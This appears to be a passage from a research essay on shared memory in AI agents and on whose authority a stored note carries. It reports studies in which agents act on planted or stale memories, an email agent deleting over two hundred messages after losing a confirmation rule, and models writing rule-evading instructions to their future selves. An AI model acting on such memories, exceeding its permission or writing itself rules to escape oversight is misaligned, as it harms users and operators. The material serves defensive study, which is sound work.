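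False information succeeded so often partly because it did not require the agent to obey anyone but its user. In one simulated case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The request was genuine and the agent chose the right tool, but it used a product number that the attacker had supplied and deleted the wrong item. Contamination between honest users can take the same form. For example, an agent may run the count that a user asked for but apply another user's definition of a year.

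Planted text also remained effective for a long time. Li and colleagues placed up to 20 interactions between the attack and the request that triggered it. The success rate for false information fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when it was stored in session history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was stored in skills. Starting a new session did not necessarily help either, since an agent that ignores a bad memory once may still act on it the next time. Of the instructions that Qwen3.5-Plus had saved to memory, 41.0% succeeded at the first opportunity, and 85.6% had succeeded after one more attempt in a fresh session.

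*After the Attacker Leaves*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), separates storing the planted text from acting on it in a later session, two stages that other benchmarks often combine. Their tests used 12 personal-assistant scenarios, including banking, email and code review. For attacks through long-term memory, they started five fresh sessions after the attack and made a related request in each.

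GPT-5.4 stored the planted text in only 8.3% of these tests, but it acted on every stored text in all five sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 22.2% of tests and acted on it in 16.7% to 22.2%, depending on the session. Qwen3-235B stored it in 66.7% and acted on it in 38.9% to 47.2%. None of the five models acted on the text steadily less often from one session to the next.

The software's design explains much of this. The software loads the memory file at the start of every session, so the model sees practically the same text each time. It also introduces the file with a directive to "apply saved preferences automatically as standing instructions, no confirmation needed". Text from a stranger's email can therefore appear in the next session as if the operator had backed it.

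Xu and colleagues made a closely related request in every follow-up session, but real users often move on to other subjects. They therefore regard the rates at which agents acted on stored memory as an upper bound.

Three kinds of written warning were also tested on three of the models. One gave general advice to be careful with stored text, another told the agent that it could inspect and edit its memory, and the last marked the memory as untrusted. The warnings mostly reduced how often agents stored the text and had little effect once it was stored. With the untrusted marking, Qwen still acted on 82.4% of the texts it had stored, compared with 79.2% without it. No agent used its permission to edit or delete an entry. The general advice coincided with a rise in the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen, from 52.8% to 72.2%.

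The memory attacks still worked on a second agent program, Hermes, but less often for all four models retested. The success rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% against Qwen and from 22.2% to 5.6% against Claude. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the models, which more often treated the planted text as untrusted when they had Hermes's larger set of tools. Hermes also scans memories for suspicious patterns, but the scanner did not cause the drop, since it recognised none of the 89 files with planted text.

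*AgentCanary* (2026), a security test of agents in working software environments, also found that most models were vulnerable to malicious text already in their memory. It attributes this to many agents trusting retrieved memories without checking them again.

Removing a harmful skill may not undo the damage if the agent has already learned from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent repeatedly built new skills from its experience with old ones. Deleting the harmful originals restored little of the lost performance, while deleting every skill derived from them restored more, but not all of it. An honest mistake could presumably spread the same way. If several refund scripts were derived from Alice's note, the hosting company would have to find and correct each of them.

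### Why a filter for malice is not enough

An operator might block a user who deliberately attacks an agent's memory, but would have no reason to block one who contaminates it unintentionally by explaining what they meant by "last year". In both cases, though, the agent can make the same mistake of using a text outside the conditions under which it was valid.

*MemSecBench* (2026) includes this mistake in its list of memory failures. It describes an agent applying a rule after losing track of the person, task or exception the rule was for, and notes that the rule may originally have been correct. A separate entry covers agents that treat untrusted or lower-authority memory as authoritative. The advice about order numbers in Alice's note could cause the first failure, and the waiver could cause the second.

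A filter for malicious content cannot catch honest contamination, which contains none. The request for a "zero" or "nonzero" answer and the remark about not confirming the deletion of a file were both harmless. Filters have a better chance against attackers, whose text may contain a suspicious instruction or address, but the scanner in Hermes and the content-based defences tested on EHRAgent detected nothing.

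Checking whether a memory applies to the current request could catch both kinds of failure, although the check can also be too strict. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents give remembered preferences too much weight, allows an answer to take a preference into account. It counts the answer as misuse only if the preference controls a part of the decision outside its valid scope. Under the grading guide, an agent can also go wrong by discarding a preference that is still useful.

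If Alice had written her refund note to get fraudulent refunds past the manager, she could have used exactly the same words as an impatient but honest customer, and the agent would have skipped the check for Bob either way. To prevent that, the system would need to know that the waiver came from a customer and that only the hosting company can waive the check, but the note contains neither fact.

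## Whose authority does a carried-over lesson hold?

Alice's refund note might hold the authority of Alice, of the agent that worded it, of the hosting company whose software stored it, or of Bob, whom the agent is now serving. Or it might hold no authority and serve only as information.

### What developers' published rules say

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions mainly by the type of message that contains them. Messages from OpenAI, operators and users rank above default guidelines, which the context can override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers the model's own earlier messages, tool results, and quoted or untrusted text. The model should ignore instructions in any of these unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority.

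A stored note's authority depends on how the operator's software delivers it, because this ranking has no message type for memory. If the agent fetches Alice's note with a search tool, the note arrives as a tool result and has no authority. If the software copies the note into the operator's standing instructions as ordinary text, the note ranks as an instruction from the hosting company. The software could also put the note in a user message, since the Spec describes that role partly as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The note would then rank as an instruction from Bob.

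Delivering the note as an operator's message is especially risky because a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one of equal rank. Suppose the hosting company's first message requires a manager's approval for every refund, and its software adds Alice's note in a second message with the same role. On a literal reading, a customer's remark would cancel the company's rule. The company can prevent this by marking the note as quoted or untrusted text. Under the Spec, the model should also disregard an instruction that seems mistaken, but a plausible refund policy might not seem mistaken.

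OpenAI published a reorganised Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Mowshowitz found that the new version kept the ranking of principals but added several pages on the use of context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these pages explain how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer.

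KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, describes the Model Spec's rules on memory. The model should not use context "merely because it is available". It should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Preferences inferred from context never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

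The last of these rules would stop the agent from skipping a manager check in the hosting company's instructions just because it inferred that customers like fast refunds. Its effect on Alice's note is less clear, because the note is worded as an explicit rule. Neither Newsroom America nor KIberblick reports guidance on memories from a different user. KIberblick's two examples concern a user's own information. In one, an agent that pays someone's bills asks before paying into a changed bank account. In the other, the model must not reveal a user's pregnancy to colleagues. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

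Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is its constitution for the Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A model that relies more on character would presumably have to judge for itself whether a customer could waive a manager check.

### The user who taught the lesson

The argument for giving the note Alice's authority is that only she asked for anything. The agent only summarised what she said, and saving a summary should not give it more authority. Zhan and colleagues build on this idea, arguing that a memory system must preserve both a text's content and the authority under which people may reuse it. *SAFE-Mem* also starts from the source. Under its rules, a user's request to remember a preference from a document does not turn the document's text into a permission.

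The refund note is a problem for this answer because Alice never had authority over the manager check, so the note cannot get that authority from her. Tracing the note to her is still useful because it reveals that the note lacks this authority.

The answer also fails for instructions that Alice was entitled to give. Suppose she tells the agent to pay all refunds as credit towards her next bill, which the hosting company allows her to choose. If the agent retrieves her instruction while serving Bob, the source is genuine and was entitled to give it, but Bob should still get his refund on his card.

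### The user the agent is now serving

Perhaps the note should have Bob's authority instead, because his request caused the agent to look it up and the agent is acting on his behalf. On this view, a memory fills in parts of the request that Bob left out. The new section of the Model Spec rests on a similar idea when it treats memories as evidence of what people want, although evidence of Bob's wishes would normally have to come from Bob.

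This works well if Bob hears the suggestion and accepts it. The agent might tell him that other customers choose bill credit because it arrives sooner, and ask whether he wants it too. If he agrees, the agent has an instruction from Bob, and it no longer matters whose idea it was. If the agent acts without asking, it attributes to Bob a choice he never made, as happened with the hot milk tea in the ShareMem experiments.

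Bob's agreement would not rescue the waiver, however, because he is a customer just as Alice is.

### The company that stored the note

The hosting company's claim rests on its control of the memory. It chose the system, it could inspect or delete the notes, and its software put this note into Bob's conversation. Bob can't tell the company's own rules from notes picked up from other customers, so he could reasonably think the agent's conduct reflects company policy. The agent program that Xu and colleagues tested even presented its memory file as standing instructions.

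But nobody at the hosting company decided to waive the check. The company may not know that the note exists, and storing the note doesn't mean agreeing with it, just as a firm that stores its customers' emails doesn't automatically grant the requests in them.

This answer also confuses responsibility with authorisation. If the agent wrongly pays a refund because of Alice's note, the hosting company may well have to bear the loss, since it built the system that made the mistake, but that does not mean it had approved the refund. If a manager read the note and adopted it as policy, the note would have authority, but that authority would come from the manager's decision, not from the note being stored in the company's database.

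### The agent that wrote the note

Some lessons have no obvious human author. An agent may compare thirty refund requests and conclude that those with an order number go through faster, though no customer said so. It seems natural to credit that lesson to the agent. Operators also give agents some discretion, and an agent that is free to choose the sequence of its questions may also write down the sequence that works best.

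An agent's freedom to choose its methods does not let it grant itself permissions. If it could create a permission by writing one down, it could remove any of its limits by writing a note. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a real case of unauthorised instructions in an agent's notes. During training, some of OpenAI's models had to summarise long tasks so they could continue after their context was cleared. OpenAI found 27 summaries from one unreleased model that resembled attempts to get around the rules, and at least one false instruction changed the model's later behaviour.

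Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model's own earlier messages have no authority and should not affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. So an agent's note that refunds under $200 don't need a manager's approval should not affect how the agent reads the company's instruction to get approval.

### No authority at all

If stored text only informs the agent, the operator does not have to work out what each contributor was entitled to decide. The 2025 Spec treats tool results and quoted text this way, and Dhanyamraju and Raghav want SAP's shared memories to be advisory. This approach suits the advice about order numbers, which the agent can drop if the refund tool changes.

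Instructions that should last pose a difficulty. Suppose Alice asks the agent to send every invoice to her firm's accounts department from now on. If the agent gave the stored request no weight, it would have to ask her again each month. One solution is to treat the note as a record of her instruction, much as a photocopy of a contract is evidence of what the parties agreed, though only the contract binds them. The note has no authority of its own, but it gives the agent good reason to believe that Alice issued an instruction that is still valid.

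Treating notes as evidence also carries a risk, because a claim about permission can look like any other fact. "Refunds under $200 do not need a manager" reads like a description of company policy. An agent that refuses to obey instructions in its memory might still believe this sentence and skip the manager's approval. To avoid that, it would have to verify that someone with the authority to waive the approval had done so.

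### Rank and reach

Much of the difficulty in these answers comes from treating authority as a single quantity. An instruction hierarchy specifies only a principal's rank, but principals also have what might be called reach, the matters they are entitled to decide. Alice and Bob have the same rank, but Alice's reach covers her own account and not Bob's. The table compares rank and reach for the parties in the refund example.

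| Party | Rank | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Highest | Every deployment of the model |
| Hosting company | Below the developer | Its own services, policies and deployment |
| Alice | User | Her own requests, and whatever her employer lets her decide |
| Bob | User | His own requests, and whatever his employer lets him decide |

In an ordinary conversation, rank alone often works well because the only user present is usually asking about their own affairs. But when memory is shared between users, Alice's instruction can turn up while the agent is handling Bob's account, still labelled as an instruction from a user.

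Ranking instructions does not solve this problem because it only settles conflicts, and there may be none. If Bob has not said how he wants his refund, Alice's stored choice of bill credit contradicts nothing he has said, so an agent that checks only for a higher-ranking or more recent instruction would follow hers. An agent could avoid this mistake by checking the choice's reach, meaning whose affairs it covers, because Alice's choice was never about Bob's money.

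High rank has limits too. The hosting company can decide which kinds of refund it offers, and its decision overrides Bob's wishes, but it can't make him prefer bill credit. If the company stored "customers prefer credit" as a standing instruction, the instruction would have an operator's rank but could still be wrong about Bob.

A stored instruction should therefore count only if it came from someone entitled to give it, covers the present situation and is still in force. Rank matters only when two instructions that meet these conditions conflict. The result of this test changes as a note moves to a later session, another user or another deployment.

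### A later session with the same user

If Alice still has the same job when she returns, she can authorize the same things as before, but a permission she gave earlier may no longer stand. If she said "renew this domain now", the permission ended with the renewal, whereas "Renew our domains every year until I tell you to stop" was meant to last. A summary that shortens either sentence to "Alice allows domain renewals" leaves out how long the permission was meant to last.

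Ding and colleagues point out that an agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually with no mechanism to detect this. Agents that start afresh avoid the problem because their permissions reset between tasks. The survey also describes a design by Zhu and Wang in which a user's stated intent applies for one session only and can narrow, but never widen, what the agent's tools may do.

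Letting everything expire would also cause problems, because memory holds restrictions as well as permissions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which an email agent's owner had told it to confirm before acting. The instruction disappeared when the agent condensed its context, and the agent deleted more than two hundred messages it was only supposed to review. Losing a restriction can do much more harm than losing a permission, which usually means only that the user has to answer one more question.

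Restrictions can also last too long. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Useful research in the field then increasingly appeared as preprints and company reports, and for months the tool left these out without showing an error. The rule came from the right person and concerned that person's own affairs, but it no longer served its purpose.

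Cerruti and colleagues built a benchmark, EAL-Bench, to measure how well memory keeps track of permissions that change over time. They studied cases where an agent's records make a forbidden action look permitted although nobody has attacked the agent. One language model, the writer, reads an organisation's messages and keeps a memory of them. Another, the executor, later receives that memory and a request to buy something, change a computer system or make a trade. The executor never sees the original messages. A ledger that neither model can see determines which requests are authorised.

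In one case, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000, and later limits the permission to lunches. The company's accounting software then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". That entry only describes the supplier, but the writer adds refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor orders $6,000 of refreshments.

If *S* is the true state of the permissions and *M* is the memory, false authority exists for an action *a* when

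A(*S*, *a*) = 0 and Aₘ(*M*, *a*) = 1,

where A is 1 if the true permissions allow the action and Aₘ is 1 if the permissions in memory appear to allow it. Every unauthorised request had an authorised twin that differed in a single detail, so an executor could not do well by refusing everything. The researchers also chose two executors that made no mistakes at all when they had a correct memory.

The table averages results from seven writers across procurement, cybersecurity and finance. In the first four rows, the writer either read the whole history at once or updated its memory stage by stage without seeing earlier messages again. The last two rows add a safeguard to structured memory that the writer updated stage by stage.

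| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, in stages | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, whole history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, in stages | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| With a rebuild from the full history every three stages | 4.3% | 96.0% |
| With an instruction to record only permissions from authorised approvers | 13.5% | 92.2% |

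Updating memory in stages, much as a long-running agent does, was far less safe than reading everything at once. Writers created false authority for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. When the memory contained false authority, executors carried out the forbidden request in 99.0% of trials. With a correct memory and nothing else changed, they did so in one of 390 trials. The executors acted sensibly on what they had read, so more careful executors would not have solved the problem.

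Many of the errors came from people or software repeating an old permission they had no power to renew. In procurement histories that were otherwise identical, the rate of false authority was 0.5% when nobody repeated a withdrawn permission, 17.5% after two repetitions and 13.4% after four. In cybersecurity, the errors came mainly from writers failing to save a valid change, which left an old permission in force.

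The writers also treated the agent's past actions as evidence of what it was allowed to do, which is the agent-as-author answer in practice. After each request, Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history recording the executor's decision, and let the writer update its memory. The writers created 171 permission records that cited only these lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the share of authorised requests that the agents carried out was 14.3 points lower after three rounds.

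To remove false permissions, the researchers tested a filter that kept a record only if every source it cited was entitled to give permission. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of authorised requests that agents carried out fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, and to 28% in finance. The filter deleted genuine permissions whenever the record also cited a colleague without that authority. It also missed some false ones, because a record can name the right approver and still be wrong about the amount, the period or a later withdrawal.

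Another design recorded each change in a permanent log and used ordinary code to work out which permissions were in force. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but authorised ones fell from 93.0% to 68.6%, mainly because the writer missed permissions when extracting the changes.

Neither safeguard in the table had such a large drawback on average, but both had weaknesses. Rebuilding the memory required the writer to process up to three times as much text, and its benefit could disappear quickly. In a smaller procurement test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading repetition, and 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild. The written instruction helped in procurement and finance but raised the rate of unauthorised actions in cybersecurity from 10.5% to 20.4%, because writers made more malformed updates when they had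 it. The researchers could not explain the increase in malformed updates.

EAL-Bench uses invented organisations and none of the strongest available models, so its rates may not hold for products. Its histories also involve several colleagues, whereas Alice is a single returning user. Even so, the experiments support recording a permission together with its limits and checking it against the original messages when the stakes are high. They also count against deleting a whole record when only part of it has a doubtful source. If the hosting company deleted Alice's refund note to remove the waiver, it would also lose the advice about order numbers.

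### Another user

When the note reaches Bob, Alice's wishes no longer count as instructions, however recent or clearly worded they are. This applies to her restrictions as well as her permissions. Suppose Alice told the agent never to pay refunds to a card because her firm had cancelled its card. Following that rule for Bob would deny him a form of payment that the hosting company offers, even though it might look cautious.

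Some users do share responsibilities. Suppose Alice and her colleague Carol run the same website, and Alice has allowed the agent to restart the server whenever it stops responding. If their employer put Alice in charge of the server, her permission should still apply when Carol is talking to the agent. Alice's authority comes from her job, so it should end when she moves to another department, even if her account stays open.

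Carol might disagree with Alice about restarts. In the 2025 Model Spec, both have the rank of user, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. That makes sense when one person changes their mind, but between colleagues it would mean that whoever spoke last decides. Their employer could settle the matter, but the Spec has no rank for a tenant between the operator and its users. The hosting company would have to specify in its own standing instructions to the agent which employees may decide what.

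Bob works for a different firm, so he and Alice share no business over which she could have authority. He can still use information from her conversation, such as the advice about order numbers or the option of bill credit.

### Another deployment

Suppose the hosting company does adopt the waiver, so its own agent may skip the manager check for refunds under $200. A furniture shop then gets a copy of the agent's memory, perhaps because both businesses bought their agents from the same supplier. The hosting company set the waiver as the operator of its own agent, but it is an outside company in the shop's deployment. Its refund policy therefore has no more authority over the shop's agent than a page on the hosting company's website would.

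A label that records only the source's rank could hide this. If the memory is labelled "approved by the operator", the shop's agent may take "the operator" to mean the shop. The label would have to name the company and the deployment for which it approved the rule. The shop could adopt the same policy, but it would then be relying on its own decision.

Only the developer's rules apply in both places without a new decision, and only if both agents use the same model. Those rules would not cover individual businesses' refund policies.

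Replacing the model does not fix problems in the inherited text either. Cerruti and colleagues gave every finished memory to both of their executors, and the two executors' rates of unauthorised actions differed by no more than 0.9 percentage points in each domain. That test changed only the executor, not the organisation or its rules. Moving a memory to another operator also changes what counts as authorised, so even a memory that was accurate for the hosting company could mislead the shop's agent.

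Controlling who can read a lesson does not settle whose authority it holds. Ding and colleagues mention SAMEP, a protocol that shares an agent's context across sessions and uses cryptography to control who can read it. They note that such sharing raises the question of how permissions travel with the context.

### Facts, preferences, procedures and permissions

How much authority a memory carries depends on what kind of memory it is. Facts come closest to carrying none. The hosting company's billing date is useful to Bob if it is correct, whoever mentioned it first. The agent should check how reliable the source is and whether the fact is still true, and it may need to check again in another deployment.

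A preference has authority only for the person who holds it. Alice's choice of bill credit can guide the agent in her later sessions until she changes it. For Bob, it is at most a suggestion, and it becomes an instruction only if he accepts it. Agents should be especially careful with preferences they inferred, since the user may never have held them.

Procedures also need no authority of their own, as long as they stay within what the agent may already do. When the agent asks Bob for his order number, it acts on Bob's request and within the discretion that the hosting company gave it. The stored lesson only helps it do this well. But a procedure that leaves out an approval, a confirmation or a security test contains a permission to skip that step, even if it is a script that never mentions permission.

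A permission depends on the person who granted it and ends when the grant ends. A memory of the grant is evidence that it was made but cannot extend it, so storing Alice's waiver could not make the waiver valid for her or for Bob.

One sentence can mix several of these kinds, so a memory system may have to divide it before deciding what to do with it. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes a method that could be adapted for this. A language model labels each memory by its kind of content, whom it concerns, how certain it is and what period it applies to. Fixed rules, not the model, then determine whether the agent may use the memory and for what purpose. This also depends on the request, so the agent may use a memory for one question but not another. One version first splits a memory into separate units, and the software removes excluded material from the prompt entirely.

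Applied to the refund note, such a system could give Bob's agent the advice about order numbers and withhold both Alice's opinion and the waiver. It would avoid the all-or-nothing choice that was such a serious drawback of Cerruti and colleagues' source filter. But the labels would have to be right, so the hosting company would have to supply what the note leaves out, for example by listing which decisions customers can make themselves and which need a manager.

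## Should a memory be capped at its least trusted contributor?

Many memories have more than one source. Suppose the support agent had the hosting company's refund guide open when it wrote the refund note. The advice about order numbers comes from the guide and the waiver comes from Alice, but the note combines them. Under an authority cap, a memory may carry no more authority than its least trusted contributor. Alice's waiver therefore doesn't gain the guide's authority, and the whole note carries no more authority than a customer's remark.

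### The rule in earlier computer systems

Kenneth Biba described a version of this rule in a 1977 report on secure military computers. Biba wanted to stop unreliable information from corrupting important files, so every program and file had an integrity level. Lecture notes from Purdue University summarise several of the resulting policies. Under one of them, a program *s* that reads a file *o* drops to the level

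min(i(*s*), i(*o*)),

where i is the integrity level. The program may then change only files at or below its new level. Biba proved that under this policy information never ends up in a file with a higher level than the one it started in, however many programs handle it on the way. The equivalent for an agent would be that Alice's remark gains nothing by passing through a transcript, a summary and a shared pool before it reaches Bob.

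Dorothy Denning had published a more general model in 1976, with an operation for combining any two classes of information. In Purdue University's notes on the model, A ⊕ B is the class of information that includes material from both A and B. If the classes measure secrecy, a report that mixes public and secret material is secret, and if they measure trust, the report is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part.

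Biba's levels concerned the damage that tampering could do, whereas authority concerns the right to direct or permit an action. The rule also applies to authority because copying, summarising or combining texts should not raise their Biba level or their authority.

### Why the label must come from the channel

The cap depends on labelling the contributors correctly, and a memory's wording is a poor guide to who they were. "Management has approved refunds without a check" sounds like an approval whether it came from a manager, a customer or a web page.

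Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's label without the consent of a trusted party. In symbols, a labelling D is malleable if there is a memory *x* and a transformation τ, available to the attacker, such that

D(τ(*x*)) > D(*x*).

Louck identifies three such transformations:

- The agent summarises a web page in its own words, and the summary looks like the agent's own note.
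- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied, for example when a company's search tool finds a document that a customer uploaded.
- The attacker plants several items that agree with each other, which looks like independent confirmation.

Louck's own system, TMA-NM, labels text by its channel, the route by which it arrived, regardless of its wording. Text from the user or a trusted tool may support consequential actions such as payments. The agent's own notes may be used only as information, and outside text cannot support any action. Anything the agent derives from outside text keeps the outside label, even if the new wording looks harmless. The output of a trusted tool also gets the outside label if any of its inputs came from outside.

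Louck compared TMA-NM with other types of defence on eight language models. With defences that checked a memory's content, the three transformations led to a harmful action in 68% of runs. With defences that used recorded links between a memory and its sources, which a summary can break, the figure was 47%. TMA-NM stopped every attack in 192 runs per transformation and still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

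Three theorems explain these results. Any defence that decides by content, or by a link that rewriting can break, allows some sequence of steps that ends in an unauthorised action. So does any system that does not fix a text's source label when storing it. No such sequence exists in a system that fixes the label at storage and restricts how anyone can raise it.

Louck proved these statements by using a program to enumerate every state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. The safe design had 3,270 reachable states, none of which broke the rule. Louck also checked that each type of step preserves safety and argued by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions. These results assume that the channel labels are correct. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, its output gets the wrong label from the start.

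TMA-NM also has a rule for raising authority, since a permanent cap would block useful actions. An action based on outside text may go ahead if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value, such as the account to be paid. Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no common supplier of data. Without that confirmation, the user has to approve the action. The approval covers only that tool, value and amount, and the agent can use it only once.

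A test in which the attacker controlled two trusted sources run by the same organisation showed why sources need to be independent. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time against a system that only counted sources, but never against one that checked who ran them. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded against both systems. Removing the rule for raising authority kept successful attacks at zero but cut task completion from 96% to 77%. The benchmark deliberately included tasks that needed confirmed outside information, so the loss in ordinary work could be larger or smaller.

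TMA-NM does not fully cover Bob's refund. Louck studied the memory of a single agent and put memory shared between agents out of scope. The paper lists another user's message among the things an attacker might control, but TMA-NM gives text from the user channel a label that can support actions. Each memory also records a scope, but the published procedure for approving an action does not use it, so the procedure checks where a value came from without checking whose business it concerns.

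### Two users on a single scale

The gap is easiest to see on a scale with three levels:

outside text < user < operator.

The refund note draws on a customer, Alice, and an operator's document, so its label is min(user, operator) = user. The cap has worked as intended, because the company's guide has not raised Alice's waiver to the operator's level. When Bob asks for a refund, his session retrieves the note. Bob is also a user, so Alice's wish has the same standing in his session as his own instructions. The agent may still skip the check, even though nothing has risen in rank.

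A single scale records rank but leaves out reach, the matters a party is entitled to decide. Each label therefore needs two parts, a rank *r* and a set *D* of the decisions that the party may make. When two texts contribute to a memory, the combined label is

(min(*r*₁, *r*₂), *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂).

The memory may direct or permit only actions in the remaining set. Alice's set covers her own requests and Bob's covers his, with no overlap. The table compares the two kinds of label.

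| Contributors | Label on one scale | Label with reach |
|---|---|---|
| Refund guide | Operator | Operator, for the company's services |
| Alice and the refund guide | User | User, for Alice's own choices |
| Alice and Bob | User | User, for nothing |
| Alice and a web page | Outside text | Outside text, for nothing |

With the second kind of label, the refund note has no force in Bob's session. If *D* lists matters as well as people, the waiver also has no force in Alice's later sessions, because she never had the authority to waive the manager check. For agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues likewise require separately that authority not rise as text moves through the system and that scope not widen.

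Labels of this kind have a precedent in research on privacy. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, considered programs that combine data from people who do not trust one another. Their labels name each owner of the data and the readers that owner allows. For example, the label

{*o*₁: *r*₁, *r*₂; *o*₂: *r*₂, *r*₃}

means that the first owner allows readers *r*₁ and *r*₂, while the second allows *r*₂ and *r*₃. Only *r*₂ may read the data, since only *r*₂ is on both lists. Data derived from several sources keeps the conditions of every owner.

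In one of Myers and Liskov's examples, each customer of a bank sets a policy for their own account data. The bank may read the data but cannot pass it on, because the policy belongs to the customer. An owner can relax only its own conditions. Their later article, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, explains that earlier systems left such exceptions to a universally trusted party, which makes no sense where the participants distrust each other. The article also extends the labels from privacy to integrity.

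Their main subject was who may read data, but the same structure works for whose decisions a memory may affect. Alice could give up her claim to bill credit, but she could not apply that choice to Bob's refund.

The table also shows a drawback of taking the overlap. The guide alone applies to every customer, but once the agent merges it with Alice's remark, the result applies only to Alice, so the company's instruction about order numbers no longer applies to Bob. This is a good reason for a memory system to keep the two statements separate.

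### Separate labels for each claim

*SAFE-Mem* describes a system that does this. It divides memories into claims, each a single statement, and gives every claim a kind, an authority and a scope. The kind states how much of the agent's conduct the claim would determine if the agent adopted it. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are:

| Kind | Effect if the agent adopts the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
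| Description | Reports what a source said and binds nobody | A review ranks one product first |
| Attribute | Settles answers about a person or thing | Alice works in accounts |
| Preference | Guides choices made for a person | Alice likes bill credit |
| Rule | Applies whenever its condition is met | Send every invoice to accounts |
| Permission | Changes what the agent may do or whom it may trust | Skip the manager for small refunds |

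The authority is the strongest kind of claim that the source is able to establish, and it depends only on the channel. Users' own messages can establish anything up to a permission, but only for themselves. Another speaker in a conversation can establish attributes. Web pages, documents and tool outputs can establish only descriptions. If *κ* is the kind of a claim *c* and *α* is its authority, the claim's effective level is

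λ(*c*) = min(*κ*(*c*), *α*(*c*)).

A permission granted by a web page therefore counts only as a description of what the page said. The minimum also applies when the source has more authority than the claim. If Alice mentions that a colleague prefers card refunds, her message has high authority, but the claim is only a description, so it cannot guide choices made for Alice.

When a request arrives, a language model reads it and decides what kind of claim an answer would need and whom the request concerns. If *u* is the required kind and *t* is the person concerned, a claim may enter the model's context only if

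λ(*c*) ≥ *u*, and either *u* is a description or *t* is within the claim's scope.

The paper illustrates this with a user who asks an agent to remember that her team buys only services hosted in the EU, and to summarise a product review. The review contains a hidden line saying that the team has approved a password manager called LockNest. When she asks three weeks later what the review said, the answer needs only a description, so the agent can report the supposed approval as a claim in the review. When she asks which password manager to introduce, the answer needs a preference or something stronger, so the system leaves out the supposed approval and supplies her rule about EU hosting.

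Only an explicit user request to remember something can raise a claim's authority, and only as far as the kind the user named. A user can still mistakenly give a web page's recommendation their own authority by accepting the agent's suggestion to remember it.

### What SAFE-Mem gained and lost

The main test used MPBench, a set of requests with outside material such as web pages and emails. Some of this material is written to plant a preference, policy or permission in the agent's memory. The researchers scored 2,999 attacks, 249 cases in which the user really had asked the agent to remember something, and 2,607 harmless cases in which a document merely suggested a fact about the user. The harmless cases tested whether the agent would assert that fact. The table gives the results with the model GPT-5.6-terra.

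| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Requested memories recalled | Suggested facts not asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 35.1% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 9.6% | 94.7% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

SAFE-Mem stopped about as many attacks as TMA-NM and kept far more of what users had asked for. The results were similar with three other models, although TMA-NM stopped slightly more attacks on each.

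The comparison is somewhat unfair to TMA-NM. The researchers tested a strict version that withheld every memory derived from outside material, and users' requests to remember something usually came with such material. Louck also designed the system to guard actions and accepted that outside text might still influence answers, but MPBench scores answers. A version closer to Louck's purpose, which restricted only security-relevant values, let 39.4% of attacks through on MPBench. The results show that withholding whole memories is too blunt a way to protect answers, but they do not contradict Louck's finding that the system still allowed legitimate actions.

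The last column of the table shows a weakness in SAFE-Mem. In about half of the harmless cases, the agent still asserted something about the user that a document had only suggested. With TMA-NM, the agent rarely did this, because TMA-NM had withheld nearly everything.

The system also depends on a language model to work out what a request needs. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with human labels on the exact kind of need for 84.7% of requests. It correctly separated requests that needed only a description from all others in 94.0% of cases, and this distinction matters most for limiting the authority of outside text. The older GPT-4o-mini scored 68.7% and 85.3% on the same two measures.

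The labels were hard to exploit, since an attacker could change what a page said but not the record of how it had arrived. The researchers rewrote every attack in several ways, for example by signing the text with the user's name or adding a fake request to remember it. The most effective rewriting raised the success rate against an undefended Claude Haiku 5.5 from 10.9% to 30.9%, but against SAFE-Mem only from 1.5% to 2.1%.

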